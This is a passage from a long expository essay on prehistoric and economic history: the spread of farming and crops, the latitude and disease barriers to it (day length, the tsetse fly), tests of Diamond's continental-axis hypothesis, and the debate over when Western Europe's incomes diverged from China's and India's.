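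Nobody lived on Tonga or Vanuatu before these voyagers arrived. The few genomes from the first settlers show almost entirely East Asian ancestry, although the voyagers had sailed past New Guinea, where people had farmed for thousands of years. Papuan ancestry came later, and now makes up about a quarter of the ancestry of Polynesians and most of the ancestry of people in Vanuatu. People in Vanuatu still speak Austronesian languages, so language is a poor guide to how many newcomers a place received.

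### Rice, millet and the crops of South Asia

Rice began to spread out of central China between 6000 and 3000 BC or later, according to *Modelling the Geographical Origin of Rice Cultivation in Asia*. By about 2000 BC, rice farmers were living in northern Vietnam, nearly 1,900 km from the lower Yangtze. Because the starting date is uncertain, rice could have spread at any speed from about 0.5 to 2 km a year. Genomes from Man Bac, an early farming site in northern Vietnam, have roughly 70–75% ancestry from southern Chinese farmers and the rest from local foragers.

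Migrants from Korea brought rice farming to southern Japan about 3,000 years ago. *Bayesian analyses of direct radiocarbon dates reveal geographic variations* finds that it then spread at different speeds in different regions. Foragers contributed only about 10–20% of the ancestry of people on Japan's main islands today, though some of the migrants who contributed the rest arrived long after rice did. In the West Liao valley of north-east China, the share of ancestry from Yellow River farmers rose as people came to depend more on millet. Further north, in the Amur basin, where people farmed less, ancestry stayed largely local for thousands of years.

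Farming spread more slowly from the Fertile Crescent towards India than towards Europe. In *The Near-Eastern Roots of the Neolithic in South Asia*, Gangal, Sarson and Shukurov (2014) used radiocarbon dates to estimate that it spread towards India at an average of 0.65 km a year, compared with about 1 km a year in Europe. At 0.65 km a year, farming would take about 4,000 years to cover the 2,700 km from upper Mesopotamia to the Indus valley.

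It is unclear whether immigrants brought farming to South Asia or local people took it up themselves. South Asian farmers combined crops from the Fertile Crescent, East Asia and Africa, and *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic crop package* says that this mixture makes it hard to distinguish immigration from adoption and local domestication. A genome from Rakhigarhi, an Indus city of about 4,500 years ago, has much Iranian-related ancestry, but from a branch that seems to have separated from the ancestors of Iran's farmers before farming began. This suggests that local people learned to farm, though one genome is not enough to be sure.

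### Maize in North America

Archaeologists generally assume that crops spread across the American mainland without large migrations, according to *South-to-north migration preceded the advent of intensive farming in the Maya region*. Maize, the main example, came from the Balsas valley in western Mexico, according to *Genetic diversity and population structure of native maize populations in Latin America*. *Pre-contact Agave domesticates* reports that descendants of local foragers were growing it in Arizona's river valleys by about 2100 BC, nearly 5,000 years after its domestication. The distance is about 1,900 km, so maize spread north at about 0.4 km a year, less than half the average rate in Europe.

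After they began farming, foragers took a long time to depend on it. People in Arizona began digging irrigation canals about 500 years after they first planted maize. Maize had become central to many diets in the region by the middle of the first millennium BC, according to *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, some 1,500 years after it arrived. In Tamaulipas, in north-east Mexico, people had farmed since about 3000 BC, but *Agri-silvicultures of Mexican Arid America* cites an estimate that farming still supplied only 40% of their food in the mid-sixteenth century.

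Maize reached north-eastern North America about 2,300 years ago but the middle Ohio valley only about 1,400 years ago. *The sleeping crops of eastern North America* finds that maize largely bypassed the area where people had long grown native crops. Perhaps people there had less to gain from a new crop.

The assumption that farming spread without people migrating needs more testing. Geneticists have tested it in Belize, where they found that migrants from the south arrived after about 5,600 years ago, as maize growing increased. These migrants contributed more than half of the ancestry of later inhabitants.

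### When foragers learned to farm

Foragers who learned to farm usually had long contact with farmers and adopted only some of their practices. Many also had plenty of wild food, or lived where the farmers' crops grew badly. A plausible explanation is that poor cropland attracts few migrants, while plentiful wild food supports enough foragers to hold the land and lets them try crops or livestock without depending on them to survive. The fishing settlements of Lepenski Vir and Padina, on the Danube, fit this explanation. Koptekin and colleagues estimate that people buried there about 8,000 years ago had only 24% and 47% Anatolian ancestry.

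This hypothesis is reasonable but not well established. It rests on a few regions, and researchers mostly proposed the explanations after seeing the ancestry results. It also does not fit Denmark, where foragers on the coasts ate well from the sea and had contact with farmers to the south for about a thousand years, yet incoming farmers replaced them almost completely about 5,900 years ago. A proper test would compare wild food, cropland and length of contact across many regions, including those where the foragers disappeared.

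Western Anatolians and the people of the Rhine–Meuse wetlands lived near farmers for more than a thousand years before they farmed much themselves, and maize spread more slowly than farming families did in Europe. These cases also count against the idea that farming spreads faster by learning than by migration.

In the table, the African, Pacific, Vietnamese and maize speeds are straight-line distances divided by approximate durations. The speeds for Europe and South Asia are more reliable because they rest on many radiocarbon dates. The last column is also a rough guide to whose descendants gained from the change.

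| Region | Duration of spread or delay | Speed (km a year) | Newcomer ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, from Anatolia | over 3,000 years | about 1 | over 75% on average |
| Western Anatolia | about 2,000 years | no estimate | 47–72% in most villages |
| Northern Morocco | crossing from Iberia within a few centuries | no estimate | about 82% among migrants, 0–10% among locals who farmed |
| Tunisia (Doukanet el Khoutifa) | herding by 7,000 years ago, crops much later | no estimate | 8%, later about 24% |
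| Rhine–Meuse wetlands | 1,300 years to first farming, 2,500 to reliance on it | no estimate | 50–60% |
| Bantu expansion | 2,000–4,800 years | 1–2 | 70% or more in most populations |
| Austronesian expansion, Taiwan to Tonga | about 1,300 years | over 6 | nearly 100% at first, about 75% in Polynesians today |
| Rice, Yangtze to northern Vietnam | 1,000–4,000 years | 0.5–2 | about 70–75% |
| Rice in Japan | up to about 1,000 years on the main islands | varied by region | 80–90% today, including later migrants |
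| South Asia, to the Indus | about 4,000 years | 0.65 | disputed |
| Maize, western Mexico to Arizona | nearly 5,000 years | 0.4 | probably low, little tested |

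## Climate, terrain and disease as barriers to crops and livestock

Maize spread from western Mexico to Arizona at less than half the speed at which farming crossed Europe. Foragers' reluctance to farm may explain part of this, but another reason is that tropical maize does not ripen when sown far to the north. In parts of Africa, a disease limited the spread of livestock.

### Day length and the growing season

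Many plants flower in response to the length of the day, which depends only on the date and the latitude:

day length in hours = (2/15) × arccos(−tan φ × tan δ)

Here φ is the latitude and δ is how far north of the equator the sun stands overhead, which is 23.4° at midsummer. The formula gives these values for places on the routes of maize and of the Near Eastern cereals:

| Place | Latitude | Longest day |
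|---|---|---|
| Balsas valley, Mexico | 18°N | 13.1 hours |
| Southern Arizona | 32°N | 14.1 hours |
| Middle Ohio valley | 39°N | 14.7 hours |
| Upper Mesopotamia | 37°N | 14.5 hours |
| South-west Germany | 49°N | 16.0 hours |
| Southern Denmark | 55°N | 17.1 hours |

Tropical maize flowers readily only when days are shorter than about 13 hours. Days are that short for most of the year in the Balsas valley, but in the Ohio valley summer days stay longer than that until about the start of September. Tropical maize sown there in May grows tall and leafy all summer and flowers in September. Its grain then needs about two more months to ripen, but the October frosts kill the plant before it can.

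Through selection, farmers can make a crop flower earlier, often without intending to. Near the northern limit, only the plants that flower earliest produce ripe seed. The farmer has no other seed to sow the next spring, so each harvest shifts the crop towards earlier flowering, and eventually some of it ripens a little further north. If a trader carries seed too far north in one step, no plant ripens and there is nothing to select from. Maize therefore had to move north in stages, each lasting many generations of farmers, and it also had to adapt to cooler and shorter summers. A crop moving east or west meets the same day length all the way, although rainfall and frost may still stop it.

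The dates for maize fit this account fairly well. Maize spread slowly from the Balsas valley to Arizona, crossing 14 degrees of latitude. It then took about 1,800 years to reach north-eastern North America, some 3,200 km away. If it travelled by way of Arizona, this second stretch ran more east than north, and maize covered it about four times as fast. But the earliest traces in the north-east are slight and may come from small garden plots.

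Maize became a staple in most of eastern North America only about 1,000 years ago, when human bones begin to show a strong carbon isotope signal from eating a lot of it. That was some 1,300 years after maize reached the north-east and about 400 years after it reached the middle Ohio valley. By then farmers had fast-ripening varieties that suited northern summers. These varieties probably helped maize become a staple, though the native crops may also have contributed to the delay.

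Lengthening days trigger flowering in wheat and barley. Their wild ancestors sprout with the autumn rains of the Near East, flower in spring and ripen before the summer drought. Northern Europe has no summer drought to escape, and its long days make such plants flower before they are large enough to bear much grain. Most traditional barleys of northern Europe carry a change in a single gene, *Ppd-H1*, that weakens the response to long days, so they flower later and grow for more of the summer. Farmers also began sowing cereals in spring, so the plants avoided the northern winter.

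Cereals reached Denmark and Britain only about 6,000 years ago, some 1,000 years after they reached south-west Germany, and poorly adapted crops may have caused some of this delay. Day length alone is unlikely to explain it, because farmers had already taken their cereals from places where the longest day lasted 14.5 hours to places where it lasted 16, and Denmark's longest day was only one hour longer. The cold, wet climate and the foragers already living there are at least as likely causes.

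### Diamond's claim about the shape of continents

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that these limits shaped the history of whole continents. Eurasia stretches mainly from east to west, while Africa and the Americas stretch mainly from north to south. Crops and animals should therefore have spread faster across Eurasia, where they could travel far while staying at similar latitudes. Diamond thought that other inventions spread in the same pattern, and that faster exchange gave Eurasian societies an early lead in technology, government and war. He pointed out that wheels and alphabetic writing spread widely across Eurasia, whereas the wheels and writing of Mesoamerica never reached South America. He also noted that people in the Americas domesticated chilli peppers and lima beans more than once, which would probably have been unnecessary if the first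 domesticated plants had spread quickly.

Pavlik and Young (2019), in *Did technology transfer more rapidly East–West than North–South?*, give two reasons why differences in climate could slow the spread of innovations. Innovations were harder to carry into a different climate, and some, such as selectively bred seeds, were less likely to survive the move. The second reason applies only to living things, but the first could apply to almost any innovation.

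Critics reply that Diamond chose examples that suited him. The Himalayas, the Arabian desert and the Mediterranean lie at similar latitudes but have very different climates, and farmers can extend a crop's range by irrigating and by breeding new varieties. Farming also did not always spread faster east or west than north or south. It moved more slowly from the Fertile Crescent towards the Indus, which is almost due east, than towards northern Europe, and Bantu-speaking farmers moved south through Africa at least as fast as farmers crossed Europe. Since there are only a few continents to compare, researchers have looked for consequences of the hypothesis that they can test on larger samples.

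### Empires, genes and older technologies

If people move and govern more easily within one climate, large empires should be wider from east to west than from north to south. Turchin, Adams and Hall (2006), in *East-West Orientation of Historical Empires and Modern States*, measured the 62 historical land empires that exceeded one million square kilometres. Nearly 80% were wider than they were tall. In the published values, the logarithm of east–west extent divided by north–south extent averages about 0.31, so a typical empire was about 37% wider than it was tall. Chance is very unlikely to have produced this pattern (P < 0.001).

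Only three empires stretched much farther north to south than east to west: New Kingdom Egypt along the Nile, the Inca empire along the Andes and the Khmer empire in South-East Asia. Turchin and colleagues argue that these also stayed within one ecological zone, which in those places ran from north to south or was large enough to hold the whole empire. Russia expanded east along the boundary between forest and steppe and reached the Pacific by the middle of the seventeenth century, but it did not conquer the steppes and deserts of Central Asia, to the south, until the late nineteenth. The east-west pattern was much weaker in 29 large modern states, and it was statistically significant only when South America was excluded.

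However, 54 of the 62 empires were in Eurasia, where a growing empire has more room to the east and west whatever the climate. Five of the seven African empires were also wider from east to west than from north to south, which supports climate rather than the continent's shape as the explanation, but all five were in the northern half of Africa, which is itself broad. The routes armies took are also only indirect evidence of how crops spread.

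Ramachandran and Rosenberg (2011), in *A Test of the Influence of Continental Axes of Orientation*, looked for evidence in genetic data. They reasoned that if technology travelled with migrants, and migrants found it harder to move north–south than east–west, then Native American populations should differ more genetically per kilometre from north to south than Eurasian populations do from east to west. They compared 678 genetic markers in 39 Eurasian and 29 Native American populations. Their measure of difference, F_ST, is zero when two populations have the same mix of gene variants. They also adjusted for the lower genetic diversity of Native Americans.

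| Direction | Rise in F_ST per 1,000 km | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Americas, north–south | 0.0049 | 0.0043 to 0.0054 |
| Americas, east–west | 0.0039 | 0.0027 to 0.0050 |
| Eurasia, east–west | 0.0038 | 0.0035 to 0.0040 |
| Eurasia, north–south | 0.0007 | −0.0002 to 0.0016 |

The first figure is about 29% higher than the third, as the hypothesis predicts. The result depends somewhat on the sample, because the gap remained clear in only about 60 to 70% of the combinations that left out three populations from each continent.

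The other two rows are less favourable to Diamond. Within Eurasia, distance from north to south had no detectable effect, although it should have mattered more than distance from east to west if Diamond is right. Within the Americas, the intervals for the two directions overlap. Ramachandran and Rosenberg acknowledge that small, isolated groups of first settlers could have left large genetic differences across the Americas long before anyone farmed. They also stress that they assumed technology moved with people. This assumption is doubtful for maize in North America.

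Pavlik and Young tested the spread of technologies directly. According to Marginal Revolution's *Evidence for the Continental Axis Hypothesis* (2019), they used estimates of which ancient and early modern technologies people had adopted in the territory of each present-day country to test how far adoption depended on neighbours' earlier adoption. Neighbours to the east and west generally had a stronger influence than neighbours to the north and south. This supports Diamond more directly than evidence from empires or genes does. However, *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that explains the effect of distance by how often people interact, finds that distance also slows the spread of technologies between countries more along the north–south axis. Since day length does not stop machines from working, countries at similar latitudes may share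 technologies partly because they trade more, have similar incomes or have a common political history.

### Was Eurasia really easier to cross?

None of these tests establishes whether Eurasia had weaker environmental barriers. Chira, Gray and Botero (2024) tested this in *Geography is not destiny*, separately from whether such barriers matter.

The researchers began with a database of 1,094 traditional mainland societies and paired each with up to 100 of its nearest neighbours. For every pair, they recorded whether the two societies matched on traits such as type of livestock, housing and inheritance rules, with 54 traits in the final analysis. They used two climate scores, one for temperature and one for aridity, which combined the average, variability and predictability of the weather. For each score, a computer search found the route between the two societies with the least total change,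 and that total measured the climate barrier. A similar search using slopes measured how hard it was to travel between them. The researchers then estimated how much each barrier lowered the odds that a pair shared a trait, after allowing for common ancestry (from a family tree of languages) and for what either society could have picked up from other neighbours.

Barriers usually lowered the odds that two societies shared a custom. Long or difficult journeys had a larger effect than differences in climate, so terrain and distance were probably the greater obstacle for most customs. Societies separated by any of the barriers were less likely to keep the same kind of animals or to get their food in the same way. But a difference in temperature did not make them less likely to share a main type of crop. Chira and colleagues take this as a sign that crops adapt well. However, the records put all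 cereals in one class, so a society that grew barley and one that grew rice would count as sharing a crop type.

For the second question, the researchers took 16 regions where people had domesticated plants or animals and measured the barriers between the societies in each region and two groups: their 100 nearest neighbours, and their 100 nearest neighbours at least 2,500 km away. Eurasian regions did not have consistently lower barriers than regions elsewhere. The Fertile Crescent, Diamond's main example, had some of the stronger barriers, because deserts surround its well-watered land. The Chinese regions had low aridity barriers, but the lower Yangtze and the northern plateau were among the hardest to travel out of. Eurasia had no clear advantage under reconstructed climates for 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago either.

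This is the best available test, and it weakens the claim that Eurasia was unusually uniform, but it does not entirely refute Diamond. The climate scores leave out day length, the one condition that stays the same along a line of latitude. The comparison also averages the barriers around each region, whereas a crop needs only one passable route. The Arabian desert raises the average for the Fertile Crescent, but farmers still left through Anatolia. There is good biological evidence that a crop moves more easily along its own latitude, but much less support for the claim that this gave Eurasia its lead.

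### The tsetse fly and cattle in Africa

Livestock can usually tolerate a wider range of climates than crops, but disease can keep them out of a region. The tsetse fly lives only in Africa, mainly in warm, humid woodland and bush. It feeds on blood and passes on single-celled parasites called trypanosomes. In cattle, the parasites multiply in the blood and destroy red blood cells, causing fever, anaemia, wasting and often death within months. Many wild animals carry the same parasites without falling ill, so a herd can catch the disease in places where no one has kept cattle before. Some West African breeds have considerable resistance, but they descend from herds that lived with the fly for thousands of years.

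Cattle-keeping stalled as it moved south. Herders lived in the Sahara by about 7,000 years ago, when it was much wetter, and around Lake Turkana in northern Kenya by 5,000 to 4,500 years ago. Large herds became common in southern Kenya, several hundred kilometres further south, only a little over 3,000 years ago. Sheep reached southern Africa about 2,000 years ago, and cattle probably came somewhat later. Tsetse flies are a likely reason for these delays, since herders had to find open, dry or high country where the flies were scarce. But wildebeest and ticks carry other fatal cattle diseases in the same region, and archaeologists cannot easily tell which disease killed a herd.

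In *The Effect of the TseTse Fly on African Development*, the economist Marcella Alsan (2015) studied how the fly harmed African farmers by comparing ethnic groups in places that suited it with groups in places that did not. She could not simply use maps of where tsetse live today, because people drive the fly out by clearing bush, and dense, well-organized populations clear more of it. A draft of the study (Alsan 2012) explains that she used the insect's physiology to build an index of how well each place's climate suits the fly, regardless of what people did to the land.

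Groups in suitable areas were less likely to keep domesticated animals, use the plough or have a centralized government, and they lived at lower population densities. In the draft, they were also more likely to keep slaves and to practise shifting cultivation, in which farmers clear new plots as old ones lose fertility. Alsan argues that farmers without draught animals could not produce much surplus, which a state needs to support itself.

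Hot, humid places might differ in these ways for reasons unrelated to the fly, such as poor soil. Alsan therefore ran a placebo test, looking for the same correlations in the tropics outside Africa, where the climate can suit tsetse but the fly is absent. She did not find them. This is good evidence against a general effect of tropical climate, although it is less informative for the Americas, where people had few large domesticated animals in any climate. The test also does not rule out other problems particular to Africa, such as the mosquito that spreads malaria most efficiently, which also favours warm, humid places.

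### When ships carried crops across the Atlantic

After Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492, ships began to carry plants, animals and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world. Historians call this the Columbian exchange. It gives a rough test of what happens when a barrier disappears at a known date.

Maize took nearly 7,000 years to spread from where it was domesticated to north-eastern North America. Ships then carried it to Spain within a few years of 1492, to the West African coast during the sixteenth century and to China by the middle of that century. Ships also let farmers avoid the slow breeding needed to adapt a crop to a new latitude. Caribbean maize grew well in southern Spain but poorly in northern Europe, where farmers later did better with varieties Native Americans had already adapted to northern summers.

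Maize took much longer to come into wide use than to arrive. In China it became a major crop mainly in the eighteenth century, when settlers planted it on hillsides too steep or dry for rice. Farmers in parts of West Africa relied on it fairly early, but in much of southern Africa it became the main staple only in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

Potatoes spread even more slowly. They reached Spain around 1570, but Andean potatoes form tubers when days are about 12 hours long. In much of Europe, the first ones therefore produced little before the autumn frosts. Varieties that could form tubers during long summer days took generations to become common. People in Ireland relied on potatoes earlier, but most of northern Europe did not adopt them as a field crop until the eighteenth century. In China, potatoes came into wide use later than maize and mattered mostly in cool uplands.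 In most of Africa, they remained a minor crop.

The potato yields two or three times as much food energy per hectare as wheat or rye. Nunn and Qian (2011), in *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization*, estimated its effect by comparing places with much land suited to potatoes and places with little, before and after the crop came into use. If the two groups would otherwise have grown in parallel, any extra growth in the suitable places after the crop came into use is due to the potato. By their most conservative estimate, the potato accounts for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900, or roughly 200 million people, and about a quarter of its growth in urbanization. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Mighty Spud* gives their range for urbanization in potato-suitable areas as 27 to 34%.

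The weak point is the assumption of parallel growth. Much of the best potato land is in northern Europe, which also gained new industries, better transport and overseas trade after 1700, so comparing countries can overstate the potato's effect. Nunn and Qian therefore also compared cities and people's heights within countries, where such differences are smaller, and found effects in the same direction. A sizeable effect is credible, but the exact share is less certain. Most of the gain went to people far from the Andes. The Andean farmers whose ancestors had domesticated the potato had lost most of their population by 1700, largely to epidemics from Europe.

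## When and why Western Europe became richer than China, India and Japan

American crops helped feed growing populations in both Europe and China during the eighteenth century, but incomes moved in opposite directions. British output grew somewhat faster than the British population. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimate that Chinese output rose by 56% between 1700 and 1800 while the population more than doubled, so output per head fell by over a third.

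In a book published in 2000, the historian Kenneth Pomeranz gave the name Great Divergence to the income gap that opened between Western Europe and the advanced economies of Asia. If the richest parts of Asia were as rich as Britain until industry began, Britain may simply have been the first of several regions that could have industrialized. An earlier gap would suggest that north-western Europe was already developing differently.

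### Wages and reconstructed GDP

Governments did not publish national accounts before the twentieth century, so historians have to estimate incomes from older records. Many start with wages, because account books record what builders and labourers earned in cities from London to Beijing. A day's pay in silver is a poor measure on its own, since food was much cheaper in Asia. The economic historian Robert Allen therefore priced a basket of bare necessities in each city. It held a year's supply for one adult, mostly the cheapest local grain, with a little meat, cloth, fuel and soap. He then calculated

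welfare ratio = (day wage × 250 days) / (cost of one basket × 3)

where three baskets are roughly what a labourer's family needed. At a ratio of 1, the family could just get by. Allen, Bassino and colleagues, in *Wages, prices, and living standards in China, 1738–1925*, found that Asian building workers in the eighteenth century earned about as much as those in the poorer parts of Europe and far less than those in the north-west.

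A simpler measure is the grain wage, the amount of grain that a day's pay would buy. Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta collected grain wages for Britain and India. In the richer regions of both India and China, grain wages stayed close to British and Dutch levels until the end of the seventeenth century. According to an article that DeLong (2026) reposted, Gupta had expected the data to show that colonial rule made British and Indian wages diverge, but they did not fit that explanation neatly.

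Wage data leave out most Asian families, who farmed their own or rented land and spun or wove at home. Wage data also don't show how many days people worked. Broadberry (2021), in *Accounting for the Great Divergence*, cites evidence that the English working year grew from under 150 days in the early sixteenth century to more than 300 by the early nineteenth. Assuming a 250-day working year throughout therefore makes early English families look too rich and later ones too poor.

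Other historians reconstruct GDP, the total value of what a country produced in a year. For China, Broadberry, Guan and Li started with output in 1840, of which farming made up 66%, industry 8% and services 26%. They traced each part back to 980, apart from gaps around changes of dynasty, using records such as cultivated land, crop yields and the pay of soldiers and officials. For Italy and Spain, where output records are thinner, historians work backwards from what people could afford to eat:

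ln c = α₀ + α₁ ln(Pₐ/P) + α₂ ln(Pₙ/P) + β ln y

farm output = r × c × N

total output = farm output / (1 − s)

Here c is food consumption per head, Pₐ/P and Pₙ/P are the prices of food and of other goods relative to prices in general, and y is real income per head. N is the population, r is the ratio of food produced to food consumed, and s is the share of output from outside farming, which historians estimate from the share of people living in towns. α₁, α₂ and β come from later, better-recorded economies and must add to zero, because people eat the same amount if all prices and incomes rise together. Allen used −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, so a 10% rise in income raises food consumption by about 5%. Since y usually comes from real wages, GDP figures calculated this way are not an independent check on wage data.

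Historians usually express the results in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries. Where the average is about $400 a year, nearly everyone lives at bare subsistence. Angus Maddison relied heavily on conjecture for his pioneering tables, and his figure for China stays at $600 from 1500 to 1850. The Maddison Project, which has continued his database since his death in 2010, has replaced many of his guesses with newer reconstructions. The table gives Broadberry's figures for GDP per head, except that the Yangtze delta row is the figure for China multiplied by 1.75.

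| | 1600 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1,077 | 1,563 | 1,710 | 2,080 | 2,997 |
| Netherlands | 1,825 | 1,849 | 1,877 | 1,974 | 2,397 |
| Yangtze delta | 1,390 | 1,800 | 1,270 | 1,140 | 1,050 |
| China | 792 | 1,030 | 726 | 649 | 600 |
| India | 682 | 622 | 573 | 569 | 556 |
| Japan | 667 | 676 | no estimate | 828 | 904 |

### Comparing a region with a whole country

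In 1700 the average income in China was about two-thirds of Britain's, but in the Yangtze delta, the area around Suzhou and modern Shanghai, it was about 15% higher than Britain's. China then had 138 million people and Britain 6.2 million. China's average includes many poor provinces, so it should be compared with an average for the whole of Europe, including Poland and the Balkans. The delta had about 20 million people in 1600, roughly as many as France. *The Great Divergence Debate*, a survey of the literature, notes that Pomeranz questioned the units of comparison from the beginning of his book.

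The delta's figures are less direct than the others. Li Bozhong and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that the delta's income per head in the 1820s was about half the Dutch level, or 75% above the Chinese average. Broadberry, Guan and Li assumed that the richest Chinese region had always been 75% above the average. Broadberry and Guan (2023), in *Regional Variation of GDP per Head within China, 1080-1850*, checked this assumption with local data on land, yields and towns. They found a lead of 64 to 67% at three dates and 52% at a fourth, in the late sixteenth century. Using their ratios would lower the delta's income by about 13% in 1600 and 6% in 1700, but it would still be ahead of Britain in both years.

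Comparing the Netherlands with the delta favours Europe, because the Netherlands had only 1.9 million people in 1700, and a part of the delta with that many people might have been richer than the delta as a whole. Japan overtook the Chinese average during the eighteenth century, but it overtook the delta only after 1868, when it began to adopt Western technology on a large scale. India has no comparable regional series, so its richest areas may have stayed closer to Europe than the table suggests.

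### Did the gap open by 1700 or after 1800?

Older histories described Europe as pulling ahead from 1500, or even 1300. Pomeranz and several other historians, known as the California School, argued that the Yangtze delta was as developed as England as late as 1800. Pomeranz compared life expectancy, diets, cloth consumption and markets for land and labour, and found no clear European advantage. His evidence was wide-ranging but patchy, and did not include a continuous measure of income.

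The 1820s comparison casts serious doubt on his original date. Dutch income per head rose by only about 5% between 1750 and 1800. If the delta had still matched the Netherlands in 1800, its income would have had to fall by nearly half within a generation to reach the level Li and van Zanden found. A decline that began decades earlier is much more plausible.

Pomeranz has largely accepted this. Batson (2017), in *The divergence over the Great Divergence is narrowing*, quotes him as saying that rough parity ended around 1750 rather than 1800, although he thought some adjustments would narrow the gap. He also pointed out that two of his critics had once claimed a huge gap in the fifteenth century.

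An earlier date is harder to rule out. In 2021, Solar pointed out in *China's GDP* that the Chinese estimates implied implausibly high government spending, peaking at 35% of output. His corrections lowered estimated incomes by up to a third, mainly under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). Broadberry and colleagues accepted the point about spending, but their own revision lowered Ming incomes by only 14% on average and kept the high incomes for about 1700. Solar doubts those high incomes and argues that, if they were not real, the divergence may date from the sixteenth century.

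The comparison depends heavily on the size of the Chinese population after the wars of the mid-seventeenth century, which killed perhaps a quarter of it and left the survivors with more land. In the revised series, the population grows by 88% between 1700 and 1750. If the population in 1700 was actually 20% larger than in that series, the delta's income was about $1,500, slightly below Britain's and well below the Netherlands'. Broadberry and colleagues answer that another leading set of population estimates is no higher than theirs for that period. In a further paper, also called *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Solar complains that they dismissed most of his concerns.

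The most recent revision supports dating the divergence to around 1700. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, use Zhai's new series for the delta, built from local gazetteers (official histories of counties and prefectures). In this series, the delta stays ahead of Britain until the very end of the seventeenth century, then declines over a long period. The series uses much the same method as the earlier work, so it is only partly independent evidence.

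Some specialists, including Patrick O'Brien and Kent Deng, reject these estimates altogether. In comments under Batson's post, they wrote that Chinese archives contain almost none of the evidence needed to measure GDP before 1911. Broadberry rates the Chinese figures after 1690 as accurate to within 5%, but this is a personal judgement and seems far too confident, since it covers the years that Solar disputes. For the delta, it is reasonably well established that the gap was small or absent in 1700 and large by 1800, but nobody can say in which decade it opened.

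India fell behind earlier. *India and the great divergence*, by Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, estimates that Indian GDP per head was over 60% of the British level in 1600 and under 15% by 1871. The decline began under the Mughal emperors, well before British rule. The figures before 1800 are only estimates at fifty-year intervals, based heavily on one Mughal survey from 1595 and the records of European trading companies.

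The sociologist Jack Goldstone still argues that the divergence began after 1800. Broadberry (2020) replies that he confuses two patterns: incomes that rise and fall back, and incomes that rise, level off and then rise again. Britain and Holland had followed the second pattern since the fourteenth century. But from the 1690s to the 1830s, British GDP per head grew by only 0.34% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 200 years. From the 1830s to the 1860s it grew by 1.11% a year, which doubles it in about 63. Part of this dispute is therefore about whether "divergence" means the first lasting gap in incomes or the start of fast growth.

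### Coal, overseas land and expensive workers

Pomeranz argued that by the late eighteenth century, England and the Yangtze delta were both short of land for growing food, firewood, timber and fibres for cloth. England overcame this shortage because it had coal close to its towns and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. He estimated that replacing the cotton Britain imported from the Americas around 1830 with wool would have required about 23 million acres of pasture, as much as all the farmland in England in 1801. China's main coalfields were in the north-west, a long and expensive journey from the delta. English mines also tended to flood, which gave their owners a reason to pay for steam pumps.

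The main objection to the land argument is timing. Britain had overtaken the delta by 1750, when it imported very little American cotton, and it bought large amounts only once machines could spin the fiber. By 1830 most of the cotton came from the United States, an independent country where enslaved people grew it, so Britain did not need to own the land. Coal fits the dates better, because Londoners were already burning it in the seventeenth century. But Belgium also had plenty of coal and mechanized only after Britain.

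Allen also gives coal a large role, but his explanation starts with fuel prices and wages. London's growth made firewood expensive, so merchants shipped coal from Newcastle, and mining then spread to other parts of Britain. Trade and growing cities kept wages high. British manufacturers therefore had an unusually strong reason to buy machines that burned coal and saved labour. Allen tested this on the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine of the 1760s that spun several threads at once. He calculated that its owner would earn about 38% a year on the purchase price in England and 2.5% in France, but would lose money in India.

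This calculation depends on what spinners earned. Most were women and children. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found from English records that hand-spinners earned very little, so there was much less labour cost to save. Judy Stephenson found that the building wages usually quoted for London included contractors' margins, so the workers received perhaps 20 to 30% less. Allen's supporters dispute both findings. The argument about cheap fuel is better supported, since the earliest steam engines wasted so much coal that they were rarely profitable except at a mine.

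### Useful knowledge

High wages and cheap coal might make an invention profitable, but someone still had to be able to develop it. Joel Mokyr argues that Europeans increasingly believed they could improve life by studying nature, and that thinkers competed for reputation in a market for ideas across the continent. If one ruler silenced them, they could move to another country or publish there. In Britain, skilled craftsmen could turn these ideas into working machines.

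Broadberry and Zhai gather evidence for this view. From the seventeenth century, the number of famous scientists grew faster in Britain than in China. In eighteenth-century England, between 9 and 12% of teenage boys started a paid apprenticeship. The researchers also used growth accounting, which subtracts the contributions of extra labour, education, capital and land from the growth of output:

productivity growth = output growth − (weighted growth of all inputs)

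By this measure, rising productivity accounts for 0.31 percentage points of Britain's 0.34% annual growth per head between the 1690s and the 1830s, whereas productivity fell in the Yangtze delta. But Broadberry's 2021 version, which used different weights and a different measure of education, gave only 0.16 points.

Productivity in this sense also includes gains from trade, finance and people leaving farming, so it does not isolate knowledge. Lists of famous scientists are also weak evidence, because later historians were more likely to remember people whose countries became rich. Mokyr's market for ideas was European, so it does not by itself explain why Britain industrialized before the Netherlands, which produced two and a half times as many books per head in the later eighteenth century. Mokyr attributes Britain's lead to the skill of its craftsmen, which makes that skill at least as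 important as the wider culture. In China, however, skill did not lead to a lasting series of inventions, even though ironmasters were smelting with coke in the eleventh century.

### Competing states and Indian cotton

China was usually a single empire, while Europe was divided among states that were often at war. Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong argue in *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011) that this affected where people made things. European manufacturers moved into walled towns for safety. Food and labour cost more there, but loans were easier to get, so it made sense to use more equipment and fewer workers. Peace allowed Chinese manufacturers to stay in the countryside, where labour was cheap. According to *The great divergence* (2012), Wong does not consider either system better in general, and for centuries China's probably made people better off.

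In the 1780s the English government raised about 172 grams of silver per head in tax, and the Chinese government raised 3.4. This contradicts the old idea that a powerful Chinese state crushed its merchants, and Broadberry suggests that Asian states were often too weak to protect trade. But Europe had been divided into rival states for more than a thousand years before it pulled ahead, and Italy and Germany, its most divided regions, did not industrialize first. India also broke up into competing states in the eighteenth century without growing richer. Rivalry could have pushed Europe towards machines very slowly, but that would not explain why industrialization began when it did, or why it began in Britain.

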